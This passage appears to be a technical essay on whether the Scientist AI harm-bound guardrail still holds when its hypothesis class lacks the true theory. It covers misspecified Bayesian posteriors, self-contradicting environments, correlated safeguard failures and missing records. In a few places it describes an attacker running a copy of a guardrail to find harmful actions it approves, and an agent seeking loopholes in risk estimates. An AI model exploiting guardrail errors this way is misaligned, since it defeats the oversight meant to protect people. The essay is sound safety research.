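Under Requirement 3.32, every future variable must also share its causal mechanism with some past variable, so that the data bear on the future. Bengio and colleagues justify this by the constancy of natural laws. The requirement excludes theories in which the laws change tomorrow, but it allows a constant law to contain a clause that no past situation has triggered. For example, a mechanism with ten yes-or-no inputs has 1,024 input combinations. If 1,000 of them have occurred, the data do not directly test the other 24, and the posterior expectations for them depend heavily on the prior. The altered world-model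 that Cohen and Hutter use, in which reward stops forever after an unprecedented event, can satisfy the requirement in this way. A new kind of hazard may well involve a combination that has never occurred.

### A system smaller than its world

Demski and Garrabrant argue that the hypothesis class may not contain the truth even if nature is computable, because an agent is part of the world and therefore smaller than it. A complete model of the world would include a complete model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent itself and leave no room for anything else. On their account, a realistic agent may be unable to store even one fully correct hypothesis, let alone a large collection of them.

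One reply is that a large world can have a short description. A few pages of physics and a list of initial conditions might determine everything that happens, including the system's own behaviour. Demski and Garrabrant grant this, but write that an agent could know the true physics and the initial conditions and still be able to work out their consequences only very approximately.

A harm bound, however, depends on what each theory predicts. Bayes' rule uses the probability of the data under each theory, and the guardrail uses the probability of harm under that theory. A system that can write down the true theory but can't calculate either probability can't update the theory's weight correctly or include its harm estimate in the maximum.

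More computing power would reduce this problem for some theories but cannot remove it for all of them, because an environment can contain a copy of the system.

### An environment that contradicts the forecast

Suppose a system forecasts a sequence of zeros and ones. Before each bit, the environment runs a copy of the system to get its probability that the bit will be 1. If that probability is below ½, the environment produces a 1. Otherwise it produces a 0.

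The system therefore gives each bit that occurs a probability of at most ½, and gives the first n bits a probability of at most 2^−n. Suppose the system is Bayesian and its class contains the true theory of this environment, with a prior weight of 2^−100. The true theory predicts every bit with certainty. The system's forecast is a weighted average over its theories, so it must give the first n bits a probability of at least 2^−100 for every n. But after 101 bits the probability is at most 2^−101, which is a contradiction. Any smaller positive weight leads to the same contradiction at a later bit, so the true theory cannot have positive weight.

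If the forecasting system is a program, then an environment that runs a copy of it and does the opposite of what it forecasts is also a program. Any program that computes exact Bayesian forecasts must therefore leave at least one computable environment out of its hypothesis class. The universal mixture avoids this limit only because no program can compute it, so no computable environment can run a copy of it. A real guardrail has to be computable, so it can't avoid the limit this way.

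Demski and Garrabrant describe a less artificial case. Someone tries to map the final route of a road that is still being built, while the builders can see the map and choose a route that contradicts it. An attacker with a copy of a guardrail is in a similar position to the builders, because the attacker can search offline for harmful actions that the guardrail will approve.

The Scientist AI design partly addresses this problem by treating the release of a forecast as an intervention, an action that has effects. The Predictor estimates how likely an event would be if the system released the forecast q. If the environment waits for the forecast and then contradicts it, the correct answer is 1 when q is below ½ and 0 otherwise. An ordinary causal model can express that rule, so the hypothesis class can include it without contradiction.

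The difficulty is now choosing which forecast to release. A forecast q is consistent if the Predictor's estimate is still q after the Predictor accounts for the release of q, and no such q exists here. For this case, Bengio and colleagues allow the software around the Predictor to release a forecast that nearly minimizes the mismatch between q and the resulting estimate. In this example the smallest possible mismatch is ½, at q = ½.

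The method depends on correct answers about forecasts that the system may never release. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview of the project, describes evaluating these counterfactuals accurately as an open problem. The method also doesn't help against an environment that runs its own copy of the Predictor. Such an environment doesn't wait for the release, so intervening on the released number doesn't change its behaviour.

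### The grain-of-truth problem

Other learning agents create a similar difficulty, even when they aren't trying to contradict predictions. Suppose two players, Alice and Bob, each learn to predict the other. To contain the truth, Alice's hypothesis class must include Bob's actual strategy. But Bob's strategy depends on his beliefs about Alice, whose strategy depends on her beliefs about Bob.

In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game forever. They showed that if each player gives the other's true strategy some prior weight, a "grain of truth," and plays optimally given their own beliefs, play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain much by changing strategy alone. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the optimal strategies of players who hold beliefs over that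 class.

Small classes with this property exist. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player cooperates or defects in every round. For each round t, the class contains the strategy that cooperates until round t or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. It also contains the strategy that never defects first. A Bayesian player with beliefs over this class will always play a strategy in the class. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, destroys the property because the best response to the new beliefs is no longer in the class. This is typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

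Leike and colleagues obtain a much larger class using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult. A program can query the oracle about whether a given program, which may itself consult the oracle, outputs a 1 with probability above p. The oracle returns yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return a random answer.

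An oracle that can answer randomly avoids the contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is above ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The only consistent answer is a fair coin flip, which makes both outputs equally likely. The same reasoning applies to a guardrail with a 1% limit on the probability of harm. Suppose an opponent's program queries the oracle on whether its own probability of causing harm is above 1%, and causes harm only if the answer is no. The oracle must then answer yes 99% of the time, and the probability of harm is exactly 1%. If the guardrail makes the same query, it gets a separate random answer, so the opponent can't tell when the guardrail will let an action through.

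Leike and colleagues use such an oracle to construct a class that contains every computable environment, the Bayesian mixture over the class itself, and the optimal policies for that mixture. An agent with this class can therefore give positive weight to a world that includes other agents just like it.

However, positive weight does not guarantee sensible play. In the game of matching pennies, the first player wins if two coins show the same side and the second wins if they differ. Leike and colleagues give both players a grain of truth but also dogmatic priors, under which each player expects zero reward forever after any departure from a fixed policy. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the second loses two rounds out of three forever, although it could win every round by playing the opposite of the first player's pattern. Agents that use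 Thompson sampling do converge to approximate equilibrium, because they explore enough to overcome their priors.

A more serious limitation for a guardrail is that no program can compute a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues offer, at best, a limit-computable oracle, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the right answers. But nobody can tell how close the current guess is. A real guardrail would have to stop at some guess, which would make it an ordinary program again. An environment could then run the same program to the same stopping point and contradict its predictions.

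### Why the problem is still open

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, write in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that the 2016 paper did not fully correctly formulate or prove its claimed solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. The 2016 paper concentrated on unknown games, where convergence needs Thompson sampling, but Kalai and Lehrer asked about ordinary Bayesian players. The 2025 paper proves convergence for such players in known repeated games. Its hypothesis class contains all computable strategies and the Bayes-optimal strategies for every reasonable prior over the class. Wyeth and colleagues present the result as a solution to the full problem.

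Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, write that the problem of finding a general and natural class that contains its own learner "remains open despite some recent progress using reflective oracles." In their view, realizability works only when the agent is more expressive than its environment, and it fails when the environment contains agents of similar or greater power. This can happen when two agents run similar source code, or when one can predict what the other will do.

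The two conclusions probably reflect different standards. Wyeth and colleagues show that a suitable class exists mathematically. Kosoy and Pathak want learners that run in polynomial time, and their approach uses hypotheses that only partly describe the environment. Kosoy and Pathak's standard is more relevant to a guardrail, which has to run on a real computer.

### Can anyone check that the truth is in the class?

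*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an online note on the original harm bound, argues that in an open-ended setting it is circular to rely on verifying that a limited hypothesis class contains the truth. The verification would require showing that the system's world model is adequate wherever harm could arise. According to the note, this is the same safety problem the designer started with, and a working guarantee was supposed to make such a check unnecessary.

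Checking the class can be easier than checking the actions, and the objection goes too far if it denies this. Someone can know that one of ten committee members is right without knowing which one. A designer might be able to show once that a class covers all the possibilities, and the bound would then apply to millions of actions that nobody has examined.

This suggests that one could answer the objection by arguing for realizability one domain at a time. If a guardrail supervises a program in a sealed software environment with known code and a few unknown settings, the designer can list every combination of settings and be sure that one is correct. The argument must also cover the definition of harm, because a complete list of settings doesn't help if the harm happens outside the sealed environment.

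Physical domains are harder. Engineers know a chemical reactor's main reactions, its valves and the usual ways its sensors fail. They can build a class of models from this knowledge and test it against decades of records. But a worker may prop a valve open, or a supplier may change an ingredient, and a class that covers such events has to describe people and companies as well as chemistry. If the domain contains other learning systems, the grain-of-truth problem also returns.

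The domain-by-domain reply therefore works best for narrow, closed systems, but the Scientist AI is meant to answer questions about almost anything. In open-ended domains the objection largely stands. The main argument for realizability there is that language is general enough to express the true theory, which doesn't show that the system can compute the theory's predictions. Even in a well-understood physical domain, engineers can usually show only that some model in the class is close to the truth, while the harm bound requires the class to contain a model that is exactly right.

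## Where does the posterior go when the true theory is missing?

If the data are independent and the class lacks the true theory, the posterior usually concentrates on the theory with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. With each observation, the log of the posterior ratio of theory A to theory B rises on average by B's divergence minus A's, so the ratio tends to shift toward the closer theory. The same drift favours the true theory when the class contains it.

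Suppose a coin is fair and the class contains only two theories, heads with probability 0.6 and heads with probability 0.9. The fair coin's divergences from them are about 0.02 and 0.51 nats, so the log-odds in favour of 0.6 rise by about 0.49 per toss on average. Over 100 tosses, that average gain multiplies the odds by about 10^21. The system becomes practically certain of 0.6 because Bayes' rule only compares the theories in the class.

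The classic result is in Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966), which showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a set he called the asymptotic carrier. If this set contains more than one theory, the posterior may not settle down within it. Bengio and colleagues suggest a result of the same kind as a substitute for their own convergence result.

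Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to very rich classes and worked out how fast the posterior concentrates. Their two main conditions resemble Schwartz's. The prior must give enough weight to theories almost as close to the truth as the closest one, and the class must be simple enough for statistical tests to tell distant theories from the closest one.

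Sometimes the closest theory is good enough. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian who estimates an unknown curve from noisy measurements, and wrongly assumes normally distributed noise, can still learn the right curve. In other cases, a few odd observations determine which theory is closest. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026), a review of the field, explains that a theory's log loss grows without limit as the probability it assigns to an observation approaches zero. Suppose a faulty sensor returns 100 in 1% of readings, while the rest scatter around 0. Among normal distributions with variance 1, the closest has a mean of 1, which is far from the faulty readings and off-center for the rest.

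### A fair coin and two biased theories

If two theories are equally close to the truth, which one has more posterior weight depends on chance. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two theories with opposite biases. Suppose one theory gives heads a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, with equal prior weight. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.9 theory by 9, and each tail divides them by 9.

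In 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 10. With 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds are 9^10, or about 3.5 billion to 1, in favour of the 0.9 theory. That theory fits the data very badly, since it predicts about 90 heads and 55 is more than 11 standard deviations below that. It still gets nearly all the posterior weight because the only alternative fits even worse.

More tosses make the certainty more extreme. After 10,000 tosses, a typical difference is 100, which gives odds of about 10^95 to 1. The favoured hypothesis still keeps changing, however large its lead becomes.

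Each theory therefore eventually drops out of the plausible set, whatever the threshold α. With α = 0.0001, a lead of five heads or five tails excludes the less favored theory. After 10,000 tosses, the lead is below five only about 4% of the time, so the plausible set nearly always contains a single theory, which is equally likely to be either one. If one of the two had been true, the theorem for sequential data would have limited its chance of ever dropping out to 0.02%.

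### Overconfident evolutionary trees

In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) studied the same problem with milder biases, 0.4 and 0.6, and used it to explain a puzzle in biology. In their version, both posteriors are between 1% and 99% only if the number of heads is within five of an even split. That happens in 27% of datasets with 1,000 tosses but in less than 1% of datasets with a million.

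Exact ties are unusual, but near-ties can cause overconfidence in the worse theory over a wide range of dataset sizes. Yang and Zhu write that the method "may become overconfident before it becomes reliable." If the two theories are 0.42 and 0.6, then 0.42 is slightly closer to the truth, and the posterior eventually concentrates on it. But its log-odds rise by only about 0.007 nats per toss on average, while each toss moves them up or down by about 0.36 nats. With 1,000 tosses, the worse theory has a posterior above 99% in 14.8% of datasets. That share stays above 1% for every dataset size from 36 to 11,611 tosses.

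Biologists use DNA and Bayesian methods to work out how species are related. Each theory combines an evolutionary tree with a model of how DNA changes along its branches. One of the trees is right, but if the model of DNA change is wrong, every theory in the class is wrong.

The first Bayesian calculation of this kind used 739 DNA sites from five species of great apes and gave its preferred tree a posterior of 0.9999. The tree was biologically reasonable, but Yang and Zhu call the probability uncomfortably high. Posteriors of 100% have since become so common that biologists often report only those below 100%. Some of this certainty has to be misplaced, because the same data can strongly support different trees under different models of DNA change, and the preferred tree can also depend on which species the researchers include.

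Simulations show a related effect, the star-tree paradox. Researchers generate DNA for three species that split from one ancestor at the same moment, then compare only the three trees in which one species splits off before the other two. The posteriors vary randomly from dataset to dataset, and sometimes one tree gets strong support. Most biologists would like each tree to get a third of the posterior, since none deserves more support than the others. This random variation can occur even when the theories can match the truth, because each of the three trees is equivalent to the simultaneous split when one of its branches has length zero.

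Yang and Zhu suggest that competition between nearly equally wrong theories may be a major reason for the extreme posteriors in real studies. This is hard to confirm because nobody knows the true tree for real species. But the coin calculations show that near-certainty in one theory is not evidence that the class contains the true theory.

### The step in the proof that breaks

The proof for sequential data tracked W, the inverse of the true theory's posterior. Now let W be the inverse of the closest theory's posterior, and let c(z) be the probability that the closest theory gives to an observation z. As before, the world produces z with probability q(z), and m(z) is the posterior-weighted average over the class. Each observation multiplies W by m(z)/c(z), so the expected factor is

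Σ q(z) · m(z) / c(z).

When c was the true theory, q and c cancelled. Now they differ, but the rest of the proof still works if this sum is at most 1. Because m is a weighted average of theories, it is enough that

Σ q(z) · τ(z) / c(z) ≤ 1 for every theory τ in the class.

This holds exactly when no mixture of theories is closer to the truth than c. To see why, blend a small share λ of τ into c, so that z has probability (1 − λ) · c(z) + λ · τ(z). The KL divergence of the blend minus that of c is

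−Σ q(z) · ln(1 + λ · (τ(z)/c(z) − 1)).

For small λ, this difference is approximately λ · (1 − Σ q(z) · τ(z)/c(z)). If the sum is above 1, the difference is negative, so mixing a little of τ into c brings it closer to the truth. Therefore, if no mixture is closer to the truth than c, the sum is at most 1 for every τ. Conversely, if the sum is at most 1 for every theory, it is at most 1 for every mixture. No mixture can then have a smaller divergence than c, because an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average.

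If c passes this test, W does not rise in expectation, and the rest of the proof works with c in place of the true theory. If α is also below δ times the closest theory's prior weight, that theory always stays in the plausible set with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantees only that the theory stays in the set, and its estimate of harm can still be wrong.

The coin example, where the two theories give heads probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, fails the test. The sum is ½ · (0.1/0.9) + ½ · (0.9/0.1), or about 4.6. An equal mixture of the two theories gives heads its true probability of ½, so the mixture's divergence from the truth is zero, compared with 0.51 nats for either theory alone.

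The condition also explains why Yang and Zhu observed strong support for the worse theory when the two theories err in opposite directions, but not when they err in the same direction. Suppose a coin is fair and the two theories put the chance of heads at 0.4 and 0.42. Every mixture of them is at least as far from ½ as 0.42 is, so the condition holds. With equal prior weights, the chance that the posterior of 0.4 ever reaches 99% is then at most about 1%. If the theories are 0.42 and 0.6 instead, a mixture can equal ½, so the condition fails.

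A weaker bound can still hold when the condition fails. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, discusses a variant of the condition that raises the ratio τ(z)/c(z) to a power η between 0 and 1 before averaging. If that average is at most 1, then by Ville's inequality the chance that the odds of τ against c ever grow K-fold is at most K^−η. For the theories 0.42 and 0.6, the largest η that works is about 0.11. The bound on the chance that the worse theory ever reaches 99% is then about 60%, which is very weak. For 0.9 and 0.1, no positive η works.

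### Where the condition comes from, and when it holds

The inequality goes back to Li (1999). *Reverse Information Projections and Optimal E-statistics* (Lardy, Grünwald and Harremoës, 2023) restates Li's theorem for convex classes, which contain every mixture of their members. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) give a short proof, and the derivation above is similar. *Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015) notes that the condition usually has no name and calls its own generalization the central condition.

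Lardy and colleagues use the inequality for hypothesis testing. Suppose a bet pays the ratio of each observation's true probability to its probability under the closest theory. By Li's theorem, the expected payoff is at most 1 under every theory in the class, so a large payoff is evidence against the whole class.

Lardy and colleagues also extend the theorem to cases where every theory has an infinite KL divergence from the truth. In one such case, the data follow a Cauchy distribution, which often produces extreme values. The class contains only two normal distributions with variance 1, centred at −1 and 1, and their mixtures. They compare the theories directly with each other, and the equal mixture is best. Without the mixtures, an observation x changes the log-odds between the two normal distributions by 2x, so a single extreme value can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones.

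In a convex class, the closest theory, if there is one, is also the best mixture. It is unique, apart from differences about observations that never occur, so two theories can't tie as the two biased coins do. A designer might therefore want to make the class convex by adding all mixtures of its theories, which for the two biased coins would include the fair coin. But the mixtures of 1,000 theories can form a continuum with 999 dimensions, so under a smooth prior the best mixture would have zero weight, or a tiny weight if the designer divided the continuum into cells.

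Dependent data make the condition harder to meet. The proof averages over the next observation given the entire past, so the same theory has to beat every mixture after every possible history. If one theory predicts electricity demand best in summer and another in winter, neither meets the condition, even if one is clearly better over the whole year.

When a mixture of theories is closer to the truth than any single theory, the posterior-weighted average can predict better than every theory in the class. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) calls this hypercompression and shows that the posterior can then fail to concentrate on the closest theory, even over long stretches of data.

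### The right centre but the wrong spread

Many statistical models contain a continuum of theories that differ only in a few parameters, such as normal distributions with every possible mean. If such a model contains the truth and is smooth enough, then as data accumulate, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centered on the best-fitting parameter value, with a spread that matches the random error of that value. This result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, implies that a 95% credible interval, which holds the central 95% of the posterior, covers the true parameter in about 95% of datasets.

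Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove a version of the theorem for models that lack the truth. The posterior still approaches a normal distribution around the best-fitting value, which itself converges to the parameter closest to the truth in KL divergence. The posterior's spread matches the random error of the best-fitting value if the model is correct, but generally not otherwise. The spread depends on how steeply the KL divergence rises on either side of the closest parameter, whereas the random error also depends on how much the real data vary.

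In their example, the model assumes normal data with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1, but the real standard deviation is σ. With n observations, the 95% credible interval extends 1.96/√n to each side of the sample mean. To cover the real mean 95% of the time, it would have to extend 1.96σ/√n.

| Real standard deviation | How often the 95% interval covers the real mean |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.99% |
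| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 10 | 16% |

More data do not help, because both widths shrink at the same rate. More generally, Jewson points out that the influence of a poor prior on a model with finitely many parameters fades as data accumulate, while the effect of a wrong model generally remains.

Repeated records can cause the same error even if the assumed standard deviation is right. If a dataset contains every record ten times and the model treats the copies as independent, the interval is too narrow by a factor of √10 and covers the real mean only about 46% of the time.

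The mixture condition gives a similar result for the normal model. Here the closest theory has the real mean. For a rival whose mean is off by d, the sum in the condition becomes an integral equal to e^(d²(σ² − 1)/2). If σ is 2 and d is 1, the integral is about 4.5, so the condition fails. A mixture of normal distributions with different means is wider than any one of them, so it can fit widely scattered data better. If σ is below 1, the integral is less than 1 for every rival. The credible intervals are then too wide, and a closest theory with positive prior weight is still protected.

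## Does the closest theory still bound the probability of harm?

The closest theory does not, in general, bound the probability of harm. It can predict ordinary observations very well and still put the probability of a rare harm far too low. This is because closeness is measured by KL divergence, which is an average over all outcomes, and rare events contribute little to it.

Suppose an action causes harm only if two safeguards fail at the same time. Each fails 1% of the time, so if the failures were independent, both would fail 0.01% of the time. But a shared cause, such as a power cut, sometimes disables both, and both actually fail 0.5% of the time. The system learns from many independent trials that show which safeguards failed. The theories in its class cover a fine grid of failure rates and have equal prior weights, but in every theory the two failures are independent.

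The closest theory gets both individual failure rates right:

| Outcome | True probability | Closest theory | Contribution to the divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 0.5% | 0.01% | +0.0196 |
| Only the first fails | 0.5% | 0.99% | −0.0034 |
| Only the second fails | 0.5% | 0.99% | −0.0034 |
| Neither fails | 98.5% | 98.01% | +0.0049 |

The divergence is only about 0.018 nats, yet the theory's probability of joint failure is fifty times too low. Each joint failure lowers the theory's log-likelihood relative to the truth by ln 50, or about 3.9 nats, but the divergence stays small because joint failures happen only once in 200 trials on average. A guardrail that used this theory with a 0.1% limit on the probability of harm would approve the action, although the true probability is five times the limit.

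Rarer failures make the problem worse. If all the true failure rates were ten times lower, the divergence would fall to about 0.003 nats, but the theory's probability of joint failure would be 500 times too low.

### How often safeguards fail together

The numbers in the example are plausible. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. They also compared seven real techniques and tentatively concluded that these share many of their weaknesses.

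Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured the correlation for language models that check the same claims. If two checkers have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

The correlation in the safeguard example is about 0.5. Gorbett and colleagues found an average of 0.25 for the models' written answers. At that value, two safeguards with 1% failure rates would still fail together 26 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The models they tested made far more errors than 1%, so the correlation may be different for rare failures. More accurate checkers may not reduce the correlation much, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

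A designer could add theories with correlated pairs of safeguards, but pairwise correlations don't determine how often three or more safeguards fail together. For example, three safeguards might each fail 1% of the time, and any two might fail together 0.01% of the time, as they would if they were independent. All three could still fail together 0.01% of the time, which is 100 times the independent rate. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports a smaller gap of this kind in real data. In a set of 330 mathematics problems, 67 language models were all wrong on 17 (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to all their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Because 17 problems is a small sample, the size of the gap is uncertain.

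### The most pessimistic plausible theory is still too optimistic

In the example, the harm bound is too low even though it uses the highest estimate in the plausible set.

A theory in the class that puts both failure rates at 2% loses about 0.006 nats per trial against the best theory, so after 1,000 trials it typically has about 1/500 of the best theory's weight. A small α would keep it in the plausible set. But it puts joint failure at 2% of 2%, or 0.04%, which is less than a twelfth of the true 0.5%. To reach 0.5%, a theory that treats the failures as independent would need failure rates of about 7%. After 1,000 trials, that theory's weight would be about 4 × 10^−38 of the best theory's.

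A theory can be in the plausible set only if its weight is at least α times that of the leading theory. This limits how pessimistic the set can be. For α = 0.0001, and with each safeguard failing in exactly 1% of the trials, the limits are:

| Trials | Highest possible estimate of joint failure | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.55% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.018% | 0.5% |
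| 100,000 | 0.012% | 0.5% |

With 100 trials, the system is still uncertain enough for the bound to hold. More data then shrink the plausible set around the wrong answer. This happens even though the data include more and more joint failures, about 500 of them in 100,000 trials. If every theory assumes independence, their relative weights depend only on how often each safeguard failed, and not at all on how often the failures coincided. The system would reach the same estimate if it had never seen a joint failure. (Whether it could notice the excess by some other check is a separate question.)

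Lowering α doesn't help for long. Keeping a pessimistic enough theory in the set would require α below about 4 × 10^−38 after 1,000 trials and below about 10^−374 after 10,000.

### How close is close enough?

Pinsker's inequality limits how wrong a theory can be about any event, given its KL divergence from the truth:

|true probability − theory's probability| ≤ √(KL/2).

(Beiglböck and Zona (2025), in *Pinsker's inequality for adapted total variation*, write the limit as √(2·KL), because their measure of distance is twice the largest difference on any event.)

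For the closest theory in the example, the limit on the error is about 9.4 percentage points, which is useless for a harm estimate of 0.01%. Guaranteeing an error below one in a million on every event would require a divergence below 2 × 10^−12 nats, about nine billion times smaller than in the example. No general inequality could give that guarantee at a much larger divergence, because a coin that lands heads with probability 0.500001 differs from a fair one by one in a million, and its divergence from the fair coin is only about 2 × 10^−12 nats.

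For rare events in particular, a sharper limit is available. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) defines the binary KL divergence, which compares the probabilities p and q of a single event:

kl(p‖q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is never larger than the divergence over all outcomes, because merging outcomes cannot increase a KL divergence. With q = 0.01% and a total divergence of 0.0176 nats, p can be at most 0.57%. The true value of 0.5% is close to that, so the example is nearly as bad as its divergence allows. If a theory gives harm a probability of one in a million, and the designer wants to be sure the true probability is at most two in a million, the divergence must be below about 4 × 10^−7 nats. This condition is much easier to meet than Pinsker's, but it still requires a divergence about 46,000 times smaller than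 the one in the example.

These limits apply to one trial, and the divergences add up over independent trials. To guarantee an error below one in a million on any event in a run of a million actions using Pinsker's inequality, the divergence must be below 2 × 10^−18 nats per action.

A designer also can't measure the divergence directly from the data, because a theory's average log loss is its divergence plus the unpredictability of the world.

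Scoring theories another way would not remove the problem. A proper scoring rule, such as log loss, is a penalty for probabilistic forecasts that is lowest on average for the true distribution. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, showed that no proper scoring rule is a reliable test of whether a forecast gets the probabilities of extreme values right. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, explain that for any distribution over the real numbers, under weak conditions, there is another with almost the same average score but a different tail.

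A limit on the ratio of true to predicted probability for each outcome would be more useful than a limit on an average. If no outcome is more than 50 times as likely in reality as under the theory, then the true probability of harm is at most 50 times the theory's estimate. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) comes closer to such a limit for rare events by replacing the KL divergence with a family of divergences that can give large ratios more weight. But Bayes' rule doesn't favour theories with small ratios, and checking a ratio against data requires enough examples of the rare outcome.

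### Situations missing from the data

The divergence does not limit errors in situations that never occur in the data. Suppose every trial took place in normal operation, and an agent now proposes an action during a software update, when both safeguards are off. A theory could match the truth exactly in normal operation, with a divergence of zero, and still assign a probability of 0.01% to joint failure during the update when joint failure is certain.

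A few examples in the data would barely change the average. If one trial in 100,000 happened during an update, this error would add only about 0.0001 nats to the divergence.

The original theorem covers such cases because the true theory gives the right probability of harm during an update even if the system has never seen one. The closest theory is not guaranteed to give the right probability there.

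A guardrail is especially exposed to this problem because an agent may propose actions that nobody has tried. The agent may also seek out errors in the risk estimate. Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find such loopholes. Their question is about errors made by neural networks, but an agent could exploit a missing theory in the same way.

### Harm that the records miss

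A theory can also predict the records perfectly and be wrong about harm because the records are wrong. Suppose the power cut that disables both safeguards usually stops the log too. Only one joint failure in ten appears in the log, and the other nine look like trials in which nothing failed. A theory that assumes the log is accurate and fits it perfectly puts the probability of joint failure at 0.05%, ten times too low. The closest independent theory puts it at about 0.003%, about 165 times too low.

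Suppose we add a theory with the correct harm rate, 0.5%, and a reliable log. It predicts ten times as many logged joint failures as there are. Its log-likelihood falls behind that of the theory that fits the log by about 0.003 nats per trial, so its weight typically falls below a ten-thousandth of that theory's after about 2,700 trials. It drops out of the plausible set because it is wrong about the log, even though it is right about the harm. Bengio and colleagues warn that the same can happen to their own true theory. If the recording process fails, the data follow the theory about records, and the theory about real harm loses weight on average, "perhaps dramatically."

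The guardrail needs a theory in which joint failures happen 0.5% of the time and the log misses nine out of ten of them. As with the earlier pair of theories about real and recorded harm, the log data can't distinguish this theory from the one in which the log is accurate, so this theory's prior weight determines whether it stays in the plausible set.

The Scientist AI design is meant to leave room for theories like this. Bengio and colleagues want the system to store most sources as claims, such as "the log lists no failure," and to treat what really happened as unknown. But direct measurements enter the data as facts, so the system must decide correctly which records to treat that way. When introducing the original paper online, one of Bengio's co-authors agreed that obtaining the harm estimates probably depends on advances such as solving eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting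 a system's answers to reflect what it has actually learned, including about things its data don't directly show.

### One sufficiently pessimistic theory is enough

The bound can hold even if the plausible set doesn't include the true theory. For a given action, it holds whenever at least one theory in the set assigns a probability of harm at or above the true value. That theory can be wrong about everything else, and it can be a different theory for each action.

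In the safeguard example with a reliable log, suppose the designer adds one theory in which the safeguards share a cause of failure. It gives a 0.8% probability that both fail and a 0.2% probability that each fails alone, when all three true values are 0.5%. This theory is false, but its divergence from the truth is about 0.004 nats, compared with 0.018 for the best independent theory. The posterior therefore concentrates on it, and the bound settles at 0.8%, above the true 0.5%.

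Suppose the designer adds another theory, which puts joint failure at 0.3% and the failure of each safeguard alone at 0.7%. Its divergence from the truth is only about 0.001 nats. With equal prior weights and α = 0.0001, the pessimistic theory typically drops out of the plausible set after about 3,500 trials. The bound then falls to 0.3%, which is below the true probability of harm. Adding a more accurate theory has made the guardrail less safe, because the posterior concentrates on the theory closest to the truth even if that theory underestimates harm, while the bound holds only if at least one plausible theory does not underestimate it.

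The worse a pessimistic theory predicts the data, the sooner it tends to leave the plausible set. If it starts with the same prior weight as the closest theory and loses g nats more per observation, it typically stays in the set for at most about ln(1/α)/g observations. It can stay indefinitely only if g is zero, which happens when it is itself the closest theory or differs from the closest theory only in predictions the data don't test, such as those about untried actions or unrecorded harm.

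When data are dependent, a theory may meet the mixture condition from the previous section after every possible history. If α is small enough, such a theory is likely to stay in the plausible set forever. If it does stay, the harm bound holds for every action whose danger the theory does not underestimate. This theorem does not require any theory in the class to be true.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* is therefore too sweeping when it says that, without the true theory, there is "no approximately-correct fallback, no graceful degradation." A pessimistic theory can replace the true one, and Pinsker's inequality shows that the guarantee can weaken gradually. If some theory in the plausible set has a small KL divergence from the true one, the bound can be too low by at most √(KL/2). This limit applies only to harm that is recorded in the data, in situations like those in the data.

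In practice, though, the note is mostly right about rare harms in open-ended settings. The gradual decline allows errors far larger than the probabilities of these harms, and nobody can check directly that a theory is more pessimistic than an unknown truth. A designer could add theories that predict harm from every untried action, but the guardrail would then block harmless actions too. Under Bengio and colleagues' condition of guardrail adequacy, whoever deploys the system is responsible for a similar check. They also exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

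The fallback is more useful when the designer knows which way the theories are likely to be wrong. Two safeguards can't fail together more often than the more reliable one fails, whatever causes the failures. Gorbett and colleagues apply this limit, due to the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, to pairs of AI checkers. In the example, it puts joint failure at no more than 1%, which is above the true 0.5%. The designer needs only the two individual failure rates, which can be estimated correctly from a reliable log even using theories in which the failures are independent. But the limit has to enter the harm estimate directly, not as another theory. A theory in which the safeguards always failed together would also give 1%, but that theory's posterior would drop to zero the first time one safeguard failed alone.

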